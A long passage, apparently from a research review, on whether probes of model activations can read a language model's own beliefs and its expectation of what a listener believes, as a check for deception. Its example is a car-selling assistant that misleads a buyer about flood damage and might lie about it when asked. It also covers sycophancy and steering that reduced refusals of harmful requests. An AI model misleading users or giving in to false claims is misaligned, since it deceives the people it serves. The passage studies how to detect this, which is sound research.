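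As in the earlier study, steering improved the models' answers. Bortoletto and colleagues used a simpler method that averages the difference in activations between contrasting answers to the same story. For Llama-2-13B-chat, the share of scenarios where it answered both versions correctly rose from 47% to 91%, compared with 59% using Zhu and colleagues' method. For Llama-2-7B-chat, it rose only from 55% to 57%. Accuracy also rose on control stories, where the event changes nothing and so the character has nothing to miss. Bortoletto and colleagues take this as evidence that steering does no harm, but it also suggests that some of the gain came from the models getting better at answering questions in general.

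### Whether the oracle label measures the model's own belief

Both studies treat the oracle label as a stand-in for what the model itself believes, but one result makes this hard to accept. A probe on the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters and six layers, predicted the oracle label with 95% accuracy. A model that small struggles to write a coherent paragraph, so it would be surprising if it had formed a reliable view of events in 95% of the stories. The studies may therefore not have found both readouts that the check needs.

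A probe may be able to predict this label fairly well by detecting bad news. Zhu and colleagues print examples in which steering corrected Mistral's answer, and in the first nine, the event ruins something the character wanted. For example, a monkey eats ripe mangoes, sediment damages a coral formation, a cat crushes tomatoes, and flowers wilt overnight. In eight of the nine, someone who knew this pattern could pick the true statement without reading the story. They would choose "the vase contains wilted flowers" over "the vase contains fresh, colorful flowers". The exception involves powdered sugar and flour. The oat-milk story doesn't fit the pattern either, and the nine are not a random sample.

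That would also explain why Bortoletto and colleagues could read the oracle label from the first layers of most models but could not read the protagonist label until the middle layers. A simple test would be to train a classifier on the final statements alone. If it scored near 95%, the oracle results would provide very little evidence about belief.

The ToMi results show that bad news cannot be the whole explanation. In one of these stories, Owen moves a belt from a bathtub to an envelope, and neither place sounds worse. Probes on most of DeepSeek's heads could still predict the oracle label. But the envelope is the last container the story mentions, so a probe could succeed by checking whether the statement matches the most recent location.

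A model may follow a story correctly without believing it. For example, it can track where a dragon sleeps without believing dragons are real. At least four things could produce a high oracle score: the tone of the statement, the last fact mentioned, the state of the fictional world, and the model's own opinion. In BigToM, all four almost always lead to the same score.

Separating them would take different stories. The coworker could swap the milk and then swap it back, so that the most recently named milk is no longer in the pitcher. A character could announce something false near the end. To separate what is true in the story from what the model represents as true in reality, a story could contradict a well-known fact, such as which country Paris is in.

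In some deployments the distinction would matter little. The car seller's assistant knows about the flood only because a document in its prompt mentions it, so a probe that tracks stated facts would give the right own-belief readout. The probe would fail if the document stated that the mileage was genuine but the service history made this implausible. The assistant might then disbelieve the document, repeat its claim to the buyer, and pass the check, because the probe would report the document's claim as the assistant's belief. Truth probes trained on facts that the model already knows are a better starting point for the own-belief readout, though they also have problems.

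### Newer models and the role of word statistics

Mistral-7B, Llama-2 and Pythia all date from 2023, and even the largest of these models is far less capable than the assistants people use now. Later studies have tested newer models, but mostly small ones, and few have repeated the original probes.

The closest replication is *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025), which trained the same two kinds of probe on models that process images or video as well as text. In LLaVA-Next-Video, probes could predict the protagonist's belief from many attention heads, and both labels from some. The basic finding is therefore not limited to Mistral or to written stories.

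The evidence on steering is less clear. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) applied Bortoletto and colleagues' method to Gemma-3-4B and raised its accuracy on BigToM belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. They credit the gain to activity associated with perceiving and valuing emotions, while activity associated with analysis decreased. If they are right, steering can improve answers about beliefs without acting on a representation of belief.

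But BigToM's questions have two options, so even the steered model did worse than random guessing. *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that three models of similar size or smaller were already close to perfect on BigToM's tasks other than backward belief. These results are hard to reconcile unless the studies scored answers very differently or chose different stories.

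The models may be using patterns in how people write rather than following beliefs at all. If an object in a story is moved while a character is out of the room, the next sentence about where the character looks tends to name the old location, and a model could learn this without representing anyone's mind. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 open models 192 short passages that end just before naming a location, as in "John thinks the book is in the". They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the old and new locations. Every passage mentioned both locations twice, and they varied which came first and which came last, so a model could not do well by choosing the most recently mentioned location.

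Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had been present for the move. The best model reached 74.5% accuracy and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. These scores are low for a task that looks easy from BigToM results, perhaps partly because the study balanced locations carefully. The study left out closed models, which Trott and colleagues think might well do better.

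Trott and colleagues were mainly interested in people. They used the models to measure what someone could learn from word statistics alone, and asked whether that was enough to predict human answers. It was not enough, because whether the character had seen the move helped to predict people's answers even after accounting for the probabilities from any of the 41 models. People therefore seem to use something beyond what these models learned from text. The models could still represent beliefs, but less well than people do, so this result does not show that they rely on shallow patterns.

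A second finding does suggest that wording matters. Both models and people favored the old location more after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The human effect was close to the middle of the range for models. People often use "thinks" when the thought is uncertain or wrong. A probe trained on sentences about what a character "thinks" or "believes" could pick up this association and overstate how often a listener is mistaken.

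Small changes to a story can also make a model fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If the bag is transparent, the character can see the popcorn, but models have failed to account for this. The failure may be due more to a poor grasp of transparency than to poor reasoning about beliefs, since a model trained only on text has no visual experience. Whatever the cause, if an assistant misjudges what a buyer can see, the check will produce a misleading readout.

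Hu and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about results like these partly because some are asking whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others whether it reaches them in the same way. In their example, a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it senses a red dot would pass the mirror test for self-recognition without recognising itself. The check needs a readout that still works in situations unlike the training stories, where a shortcut is likely to fail, but it does not need the model to reason like a person.

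Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, moved from stories to conversations in which people negotiate over supplies or try to persuade each other. They had one copy of a model, either Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, read the dialogue. They then patched its activations from a single layer into a second copy of the same model, which answered questions about what each speaker believed, wanted and intended.

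Accuracy on beliefs was low in the negotiations, at no more than about 28% for either model. In the persuasion dialogues it reached 61% for Llama and 81% for Qwen. In both settings the best results usually came from the early layers, and by layer 24 Llama's accuracy on beliefs was below 10%.

This seems to conflict with the story probes, which found the protagonist's belief in the middle layers. But activations from the earliest layers still contain much of the original wording, so the second copy may have read the dialogue from them and inferred the beliefs itself. If so, its answers show that the text contained the necessary information, not that the first copy had already inferred the beliefs. A linear probe is much less able to make such inferences, so a belief it can read in the middle layers is more likely to be one the model has computed.

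## How and when a model works out another agent's belief

A probe can show that a model's activations carry information about a character's belief, but not how the model worked out that belief or at what point in the text. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the computation from start to finish in some very simple stories. In one, two restaurant workers, Bob and Carla, each fill an opaque container. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes is in one of the containers. Under the prompt's rules, characters know only about actions they perform or observe, and the model should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief. Bob therefore believes that the bottle contains beer, but has no belief about the cup unless the story specifies that he can see what Carla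 does.

### The lookback mechanism

The model appears to use an operation that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback several times. In each lookback, it copies one piece of reference information to two places. The first copy, the address, is at an earlier word, next to content that may be useful later. The second copy, the pointer, is at a later word. If the two match, an attention head brings the content forward to the later word.

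The matching uses the ordinary arithmetic of attention. A head at a later position t gives each earlier position s a weight proportional to

e^(q_t·k_s / √d)

where the head computes the vector q_t from the residual stream at t and k_s from the residual stream at s, and d is the length of these vectors. The pointer affects q_t and the address affects k_s, so a match produces a large weight. The head then adds content from the heavily weighted positions to the residual stream at t.

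For the question "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", the steps are:

1. The model labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each labelled "first", and Carla, the cup and coffee "second".
2. It copies the labels for Bob and the bottle to the position of the word "beer", which now holds a record linking the three. It does the same for Carla and the cup at "coffee".
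3. The question names Bob and the bottle, so their labels reach the last position in the prompt, where the answer will begin. They match the labels stored at "beer", and the model retrieves that drink's label, "first". This is the binding lookback.
4. The label "first drink" now acts as a pointer to the word "beer", and the model retrieves the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model needs a third step, the visibility lookback. When it processes that sentence, the model forms a label for who can see whom and passes a copy to the words that follow. When it reaches the question, the model uses this copy to retrieve information about Carla and add what she did to what Bob knows. Prakash and colleagues think the retrieved information is Carla's ordering label, but stories with only two characters are not enough to determine whether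 this is right.

### Testing the steps by patching

Prakash and colleagues tested these steps by patching. They ran Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, on two versions of a prompt, copied the residual stream at chosen positions and a chosen layer from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. A hypothesis about what those activations contain implies how the answer should change. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly.

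In the most informative test, Prakash and colleagues patched the last position of a second prompt into the original prompt. Both prompts ask what Carla believes the cup contains. In the original, the answer is coffee, the second drink in the story. The second prompt's story tells Carla's part first and uses new drinks, so the answer is tea, the first drink. When they patched at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. When they patched after layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases.

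Neither prompt alone would produce "beer". That answer makes sense if the patched activations represent "the first drink", since beer is the first drink in the original story. The word "tea" appears only at later layers, so the model must retrieve the answer between layers 52 and 56.

To test the binding step, they swapped the activations at the drink words between two stories that told the same events in opposite orders. The words were the same but their order labels differed, and the answer switched to the other drink, most reliably at layers 33 to 38. Swapping the labels at the characters and containers also switched the answer, at layers 20 to 34, but only if they held the activations at the drink words fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer changed together and still matched, so the answer stayed the same, as the hypothesis predicts.

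To test the visibility lookback, the researchers patched activations from a story in which one character can observe the other into a story in which that character cannot, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to a drink. Patching only the visibility sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer positions changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both were patched. This suggests that the lookback happens in these middle layers, where changing only the address or only the pointer would leave the two mismatched.

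These tests are much stronger evidence of a method than a probe's accuracy would be. But they only cover questions the model got right, and Prakash and colleagues chose models that answered over 80% of this type of question correctly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they did not analyse, answered 72% correctly when the story had no information about visibility and 31% when it did. Smaller models may use a different method or fail at one of these steps.

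### Other models and other stories

Prakash and colleagues repeated the patching experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and found the same pattern of results. For Llama-3-70B, they had also narrowed each kind of information down to a subspace, a small set of directions within the residual stream. They lacked the computing resources to do this for the other two models.

They also tested Llama-3-70B on BigToM, the dataset with the oat-milk story. The pointer appeared at layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59, close to the earlier results. They found the visibility lookback too. They call this evidence preliminary because they couldn't run some of the experiments on BigToM, where changing one detail of a story often makes the rest incoherent.

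In the BigToM results, the subspaces that held the information were very different from those in the restaurant stories. A linear probe reads one fixed direction, so a probe trained on one kind of story could fail on another even if the model uses the same method for both. A developer who trained a listener-belief probe on stories would need to check that the direction it reads still encodes the listener's belief during a conversation.

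Stories with three characters, containers and drinks were harder. All three models still succeeded when nobody could observe anyone else, but none was consistently right when the story specified who could see whom. The car buyer has seen some documents but not others, which resembles the harder case.

### What the model has computed before anyone asks

In these experiments, the model retrieves Bob's belief after a question has named Bob and the bottle. Before that, it has a record of which character, container and drink go together. A probe applied at the moment an assistant answers a car buyer might therefore find the information that the buyer's belief depends on, such as what the buyer has read and what the assistant has said, but not the belief itself.

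Prakash and colleagues suggest a reason for this. A model reads a story without knowing which questions will follow, so storing labelled pieces is more practical than working out every possible answer. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) makes the related point that neither models nor people could track probabilities for every possible state of the world. Even 20 yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations.

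But every prompt in the lookback experiments ended with a question, so they can't show what the model would have computed without one. Studies of how models track physical changes come closer to testing this. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that described seven boxes and their contents, listed instructions to add, remove or move objects, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". At the last word, linear probes on CodeLlama-13B predicted whether an object was in the named box with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probing at the end of the last instruction, before the sentence named a box, worked no better. The model seems to have gathered a box's contents when the prompt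 named that box, without keeping track of all seven as they changed.

Oh and Demberg (2026) reached a similar conclusion for four Gemma and Llama models in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. After an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes, the models kept the original contents stored and mostly applied the swap later, when asked about one of the boxes. If models handle beliefs the same way, a model would store a misleading answer to the buyer without immediately changing any stored estimate of what the buyer believes.

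Zhu and colleagues' story probes are consistent with this even though they worked without a question, because the statement at the end of each story named the proposition just as a question would. To use the same probe on a conversation, a developer would have to add "the car is undamaged" after the assistant's reply, and the probe might then read something the model worked out from the added sentence.

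Models also often fail to use a belief that they can identify when asked. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three models on SimpleToM, a set of short scenarios with two-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B identified characters' mental states correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It was probably answering as if the characters knew everything in the story. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%, so it had much of the ability it needed but did not use it without the reminder. All three models had this gap, though its size varied widely, and none was nearly as capable as the strongest models now available.

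There is also evidence that models can keep a running estimate without being asked a question. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave ordinary language models sequences produced by a process whose internal state they could not see directly. Linear probes could read the probabilities of the hidden states throughout the sequences. This suggests that a model will maintain an estimate if it needs one to predict each next word, although these estimates were about the process and not about what anyone else believes.

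That may sometimes apply to a listener's beliefs. For example, an assistant deciding whether to explain a technical term can immediately use an estimate of what the user knows. An assistant that has learnt to answer narrowly whenever the full answer would put off a buyer may not need to estimate what the buyer believes. It would then mislead by habit, and the check would miss it because the listener-belief readout would not show a belief. None of these studies measured what a model computes about its own listener while it produces an answer, so it is unclear which case is more common.

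### Why a follow-up question does not settle the timing

After the assistant replies, a developer could copy the conversation, add the question "What does the user now believe?", and read either the model's answer or the activations that produce it. The user would never see the question, but the model might work out the user's belief only because it was asked.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) demonstrates this problem with a guessing game. The prompt listed ten numbered options and instructed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The experimental software wrote the "DONE" reply for the model, then later asked which option it had chosen. The answers were spread over the ten options. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, about 99.9% of the probability fell on that option.

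When the prompt did not state a choice, the text before the final question was the same in every run. The model's activations were therefore the same too, so the runs could not have contained different secret choices. The model produced a choice only when it had to report one. If the software then added that answer to the conversation, later answers agreed with it about 99% of the time, so the models could keep to a choice they had already reported.

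Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" to mean the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice, which can also make a model's beliefs seem to change. When the game had no established choice, repeated questions got different answers, which another research group had interpreted as drift in a model's internal beliefs. The drift almost disappeared when there was an established choice.

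The mistake would be harder to notice if the model were asked about a listener's belief. A secret choice is arbitrary, so if a model has not made one, its answers vary. The car buyer's conclusion depends mostly on the conversation, so a capable model should predict the same conclusion every time, whether it worked this out before replying or only when asked. Consistent answers would therefore be very little evidence of when the model worked it out.

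The follow-up question still helps a developer find out what the model could have foreseen. If an assistant can explain that its reply will make the buyer think the car is undamaged, the developer has good reason to want a different reply. But the explanation is weak evidence that the assistant expected the buyer to form that false belief when it replied. An assistant that misled the buyer on purpose might also lie about it when asked.

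Information in these models flows only forward through the text, so adding a question leaves the activations at earlier positions unchanged. A developer could therefore test timing more directly by letting the question draw on the assistant's reply but not on the rest of the conversation. Prakash and colleagues used this kind of blocking, called attention knockout, to study the visibility sentence. If the model could no longer identify the buyer's belief, it probably had not stored that belief in the reply's activations, although the blocking might also have disrupted its normal processing. If it still could, the activations might contain the belief itself or only enough information to work it out.

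In a separate experiment, Shkolnikov changes what the listener already knows and checks whether the model's preferred answer changes.

### Keeping beliefs about different agents apart

Even if a model keeps a running estimate of its listener, a probe has to separate that estimate from the model's other estimates. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, studied when a transformer keeps such estimates apart. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences from two simple agents. Each agent has a hidden state that changes according to fixed probabilities, and its output is the other agent's next input. To predict the sequence well, the transformer has to estimate both hidden states.

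In this study, a "belief" is the observer's probability distribution over an agent's hidden state, not something the agent itself believes. The experiments are therefore only indirectly relevant to false beliefs, but they show what makes the observer's estimates about two agents separable.

If the agents start out independent and the observer sees everything they both do, the best joint estimate is the product of two separate estimates. Storing the estimates separately also takes fewer numbers. Suppose each agent has three hidden states, and the observer also tracks which of three actions the second agent takes. A joint distribution has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 probabilities, which add up to 1, so 26 numbers specify it. Separate distributions need 2 numbers for the first agent and 8 for the second, or 10 in total.

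The trained transformers used a separate estimate for each agent. Linear probes recovered both estimates with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. Ehrlich and colleagues then patched in a different estimate for one agent and left the other agent's estimate unchanged. The transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct predictions under the new estimate. Patching did not work this well for every process they tried.

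The separation weakened when Ehrlich and colleagues removed one agent's actions from the data. The visible agent's actions are then evidence about both its own state and what the hidden agent did, so the two estimates depend on each other. In one set of processes, the ideal estimate needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The transformers' activations also spread over more dimensions in all ten comparisons, 27 on average compared with 16.

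A conversation is more like the version with missing actions, because the assistant sees only part of what the buyer reads and hears. If large language models behave like these small transformers, they could mix up their estimate of what the buyer believes with their estimate of what the buyer has done, and a probe for one would partly respond to the other. Ehrlich and colleagues leave open whether pretrained language models keep separate estimates of this kind.

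*Mechanist* (2026) identifies different attention heads in the pretrained model Pythia for personal beliefs and for beliefs attributed to someone else. Disabling the second group made the model worse at handling attributed beliefs. But the tests used explicit questions about beliefs, so these heads may play no part in a conversation where nobody asks such a question.

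## From story characters to the person being addressed

The story about Noor includes almost everything a reader needs to work out what she believes: the milk she poured, the swap, and whether she saw it. But a buyer who types "Has it ever been in a collision?" tells the car seller's assistant very little about their existing beliefs, so the assistant has to guess them from the wording of the question and from what buyers usually know.

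The assistant is also part of the conversation, and its answer changes what the buyer believes, while the models in the story studies only read about other people. Noor has also already formed her belief when the model reaches the test statement, but the buyer has not yet seen the answer, so the model has to predict what the buyer will believe.

A probe trained on stories might also work in conversations, but its accuracy on stories is weak evidence of that, especially since a single irrelevant sentence made the protagonist probes perform worse. Research on what models infer about their own users is more relevant to the check.

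### What models infer about their users

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed people what a chatbot had internally inferred about them. According to Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, work of this kind was almost entirely about demographics such as age and gender. It also tended to describe the user to the model through artificial cues. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used real conversations instead. Their method has four steps:

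1. A model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high. Its probabilities for the options become the training labels.
2. A matrix A compresses the activations h at the conversation's last token into 128 numbers, v = Ah.
3. A second copy of the model sees the question but not the conversation. A matrix B adds the compressed information to its activations, which become h′ + Bv.
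4. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy's probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The model's own weights stay the same.

Because the second copy never sees the conversation, anything it learns about this particular user must come through the 128 numbers.

They applied this to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using about 58,000 conversations and adversarial prompts. Of the 13 attributes, five were demographic, and the rest included the user's intent, trust in AI, emotional state, and whether they wanted the truth, confirmation or help persuading someone. Linear probes on the 128 numbers matched the model's own most likely answer 75% to 77% of the time, compared with 79% to 80% for probes on the full activations and about 40% for random vectors. Some attributes were easy to guess. For example, Llama's answer was a university education for 94% of users. On a score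 that weights rare answers as heavily as common ones, the probes got 0.66 to 0.68, where chance is about a third.

Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on prompts that stated the attribute explicitly, as in "I don't have much money." These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. A listener-belief probe trained on sentences like "the buyer believes the car is undamaged" could fail in the same way, because real buyers rarely state their beliefs.

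The attributes a model infers about its user also affect its behaviour. Holmov and colleagues gave Llama harmful requests and found that shifting its activations from "adversarial user" towards "benign user" reduced refusals of the same requests from 98% to 62%. Random shifts of the same size lowered refusals to 87%, as did changing the user's inferred gender. About 25 points of the 36-point drop therefore seem specific to the intent direction.

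That direction may represent more than intent. It nearly coincided with the directions for trusting AI, tolerating its errors and chatting in a friendly way, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. This complicates the check, because its result depends heavily on how trusting the model expects the buyer to be, and a high reading for trust might only mean that the buyer seems friendly.

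Cheng and colleagues studied nine assumptions about what users want and know, including that the user is seeking validation, that the user has more information than the model, and that the user is right. They asked language models to score each assumption for a prompt, then trained probes to predict the scores from Llama's activations. For Llama-70B, the probes separated high scores from low ones with an average AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85, depending on which model supplied the scores.

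Steering along most of these directions changed how much the model validated the user's feelings, but only weakly and inconsistently changed whether it corrected factual errors. *Social Priors* (2026) repeated part of the work without steering and found a weaker correlation between stated assumptions and validation. It was 0.31 in its unmodified model, while Cheng and colleagues had reported 0.62 for a similar comparison.

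None of these attributes is a degree of belief in a proposition. A friendly, trusting user who wants reassurance may or may not think the car is undamaged. "The user is right" comes closest, but it compares the user's view with the facts as the model sees them, so a buyer who is 95% sure of something true and another who is 60% sure could both get a high score. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) uses probes to study what a speaker means to communicate, which is again an intention.

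Belief Self-Distillation could perhaps be extended to credences by asking the model how likely the user thinks it is that the car is undamaged. The labels would then be the model's answers, which it might work out only when asked. But the 128 numbers come from before the question, so an accurate linear probe on them would be evidence that the model had already mostly worked out the answer. The larger difficulty is that the method needs a fixed list of attributes, while the propositions that matter change between conversations. It would suit car sales, where damage and mileage come up repeatedly, better than open conversation.

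### Whether "the user thinks p" stays separate from p

The check subtracts one belief from another, so it only works if the model keeps the two separate. They seem most likely to merge in sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim. Probes can detect sycophancy well, but they detect that the model is giving in, not whether the two beliefs have merged.

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) wrote conversations in which a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects the claim or stays neutral, and the user pushes back. They trained probes on activations from the end of the model's second reply to predict whether the model had given in. The user holds the same view whether or not the model gives in, so the labels don't measure changes in the user's belief.

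The study mainly tested whether sycophancy about facts looks the same inside a model as sycophancy about opinions. In Gemma-3-12B it mostly did. A probe trained on facts had an AUROC of 0.91 on opinions, and one trained on opinions had an AUROC of 0.87 on facts. In Llama-3.1-8B the corresponding figures were 0.61 and 0.70, although probes tested on the kind of sycophancy they were trained on all scored above 0.90. A listener-belief probe trained on facts might therefore detect a listener's opinions well in one model and miss them in another.

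Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied models that abandon a correct answer after the user doubts it. The most influential attention heads attended especially to the user's expressions of doubt. The direction for giving in overlapped only slightly with truthfulness directions from earlier research. This is some evidence that a model can give in without changing what it represents as true, though truth directions found with different data may also differ from one another.

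In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that a model often gives in to a user because it treats the user's claim as evidence. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions with a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed experts and reference works far more often than they followed users, and they followed users somewhat more often than neutral third parties.

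In another test, the prompt told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. If models were agreeing only to please the user, the effect should have been smaller when the user could not see the answer. But both prompts also said that only factual correctness would count, which may have discouraged the model from trying to please the user.

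The models that resisted users also tended to resist credible sources. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Shapira and colleagues then took two smaller models and, in each, set to zero 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic but also less willing to accept correct information from credible sources. When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from credible sources, about a third matched the original set, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection on new samples.

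If this account is right, a model can represent "the buyer thinks the car is undamaged" separately from its own belief, and that representation can still raise its own credence that the car is undamaged. Suppose the buyer, still at 0.60, remarks that the car looks fine, and the assistant's credence rises from 0.02 to 0.30. The belief gap after the misleading answer drops from 0.95 to 0.67, but the gap under silence drops by the same amount, so the induced gap is still 0.37. If the assistant's credence rose to 0.80, the answer would appear to bring the buyer's credence slightly closer to the assistant's, with a gap of 0.17 instead of 0.20 under silence. That result would be correct if the assistant's credence had really changed, but wrong if the own-belief probe had merely picked up the buyer's remark.

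*BASIL* (2025) measures how a model's stated probability changes when a third party holds a belief, and how much more it changes when the user holds it. A developer could use the same control for probes by comparing their readings on "I think the car is undamaged" and "My brother thinks the car is undamaged." A listener-belief readout should respond much more to the first. If it responds equally to both, it is probably detecting the claim rather than who believes it.

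### When the user's belief is false

Models also make the opposite mistake, in which their own view of the facts affects what they say the user believes. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions that state a belief and then ask whether the speaker holds it. The answer should be yes even if the belief is false. Models averaged 80.7% on tasks about other people's beliefs and 54.4% on tasks about the user's own, according to the paper's leaderboard.

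The 2025 journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy on first-person beliefs fell from 98.2% for true beliefs to 64.4% for false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Both models are old, and current ones may do much better.

A model with 14.4% accuracy may still represent what the user believes. The user has just stated the belief, and a model trained to correct errors may respond to "Do I believe this?" by correcting the belief instead of reporting it. Probing the activations during these questions would help distinguish a failure to represent the belief from a failure to report it. The results also give a reason not to use a model's answers as labels for a listener-belief probe, since the labels would be least reliable when the listener is wrong.

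In sycophancy, the model's belief moves towards the user's, while in the first-person failures, the model's account of the user's belief moves towards what the model itself believes. If either shift happens in the activations, the gap between the two beliefs will look smaller than it should, and the check will tend to miss deception that leaves a user believing something false.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) argues that models store what a story character believes and what is true in the same internal place, and keep the two separate by controlling which one gets routed there. A probe at that place would read whichever value the model is using. If models store users' beliefs in the same way, a developer could not assume that one fixed direction always holds the listener's belief and another always holds the model's own.

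### Reading a listener's state during a conversation

Persuasion research follows a listener through a whole conversation. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B to predict whether the listener had been persuaded, the listener's personality, and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations, with about 100 examples for each label, and tested them on other synthetic conversations and on real ones in which one person asked another to donate to charity.

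In the human conversations, the persuasion probe worked best around the middle, when people usually said whether they would donate. In one conversation its output fell sharply when the listener refused, then rose at "Have a nice day!" The rise seems to reflect politeness rather than persuasion. In the synthetic conversations, where listeners usually decided at the end, the probe reached a perfect AUROC on the second-to-last turn.

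These results suggest that a probe can follow a listener's reactions, but reading a reaction is easier than predicting a belief. When a person has just agreed to donate, for example, their words already reveal most of what the probe has to detect. The probed model was also an onlooker that wrote none of the persuader's words.

For the human data, the label was whether the person donated, which doesn't establish what they believed. Someone might donate out of embarrassment without believing anything new about the charity, or believe everything they were told and not donate. Most of the available conversations were persuasive, so Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write extra unpersuasive examples. Differences in writing style may therefore have helped the probe.

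A more flexible approach is to train a language model to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. Holmov and colleagues describe one such method, LatentQA, which other researchers have used to extract open-ended descriptions of users. Activation oracles take a similar approach. A developer could ask such a tool, "What does the user now believe about the car's condition?" without training a new probe for each proposition.

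The drawback is that the tool is itself a language model, so it could infer the buyer's belief even if the assistant never had, like the second copy in the patching study of dialogues. Giving the tool the conversation's text instead of the activations would help test for this. If it answered just as well, its success with the activations would be little evidence of what the assistant expected.

The table shows what the main studies of users and listeners trained their probes to predict.

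| Study | What the probes predict | Source of the training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Holmov and colleagues | The user's attributes and intentions | The model's own answers about the user |
| Cheng and colleagues | What the user wants, and whether the user is right or better informed | Scores from language models |
| Baez and colleagues | Whether the model gives in to the user | GPT-5's judgement of the conversation |
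| Genadi and colleagues | Whether the model abandons a correct answer | A judge model's marking of both answers |
| Jaipersaud and colleagues | Whether the listener is persuaded, the listener's personality and the persuader's strategy | Synthetic conversations |

None of them predicts how strongly a listener believes a proposition. No published test seems to compare such a readout, taken from the speaking model, with what a real listener believes. Relevant work is spread over several fields, though, so such a test could easily have gone unnoticed.

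### What the model expects and what the listener believes

Even a perfect readout would give only the belief the model expects its listener to have. If the assistant expects a trusting buyer to reach 0.97, but the real buyer distrusts car dealers and stays at 0.60, the induced gap is 0.37 even though the answer has had no effect. The readout would accurately reflect the assistant's mistaken expectation about the buyer.

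Some evidence suggests that models misjudge their users. Cheng and colleagues showed people questions that hinted the writer wanted reassurance. When the question was for another person, 94% of responses said the asker wanted comfort or encouragement. When people imagined asking an AI, 58% said they would expect this. The models' assumptions were closer to the first figure. The two groups answered differently worded questions, which may explain part of the difference, but people also expected more information from an AI in a second test with more similar wording.

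A model may also rely heavily on assumptions about a typical user. In Holmov and colleagues' study, most of each user's compressed vector was common to all users, and this shared part corresponded to a middle-income European man with harmless intentions. If expected beliefs work similarly, the readout for an unusual buyer could mostly describe an average one. A buyer who had worked in a garage might notice that the assistant had avoided the subject of floods, but the assistant would still expect its answer to reassure them.

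These mistakes complicate any test of the readout. Suppose a developer asks buyers what they believe after each answer and finds that the readout is often wrong. The total error has two parts:

readout − buyer's belief = (readout − model's expectation) + (model's expectation − buyer's belief)

The first part is the probe's error and the second is the model's. If the readout is 0.97 and the buyer reports 0.60, the total error of 0.37 could come entirely from the probe or entirely from the model misjudging the buyer. The two errors can also cancel, so a readout that matches the buyer's answer could still be wrong about what the model expected.

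Asking the model to play the listener does not remove the problem. *Assertion and Belief* gives models both roles and checks whether their conclusions as listeners fit what they would say as speakers. A model could be perfectly consistent in this way and still expect people to draw conclusions they don't.

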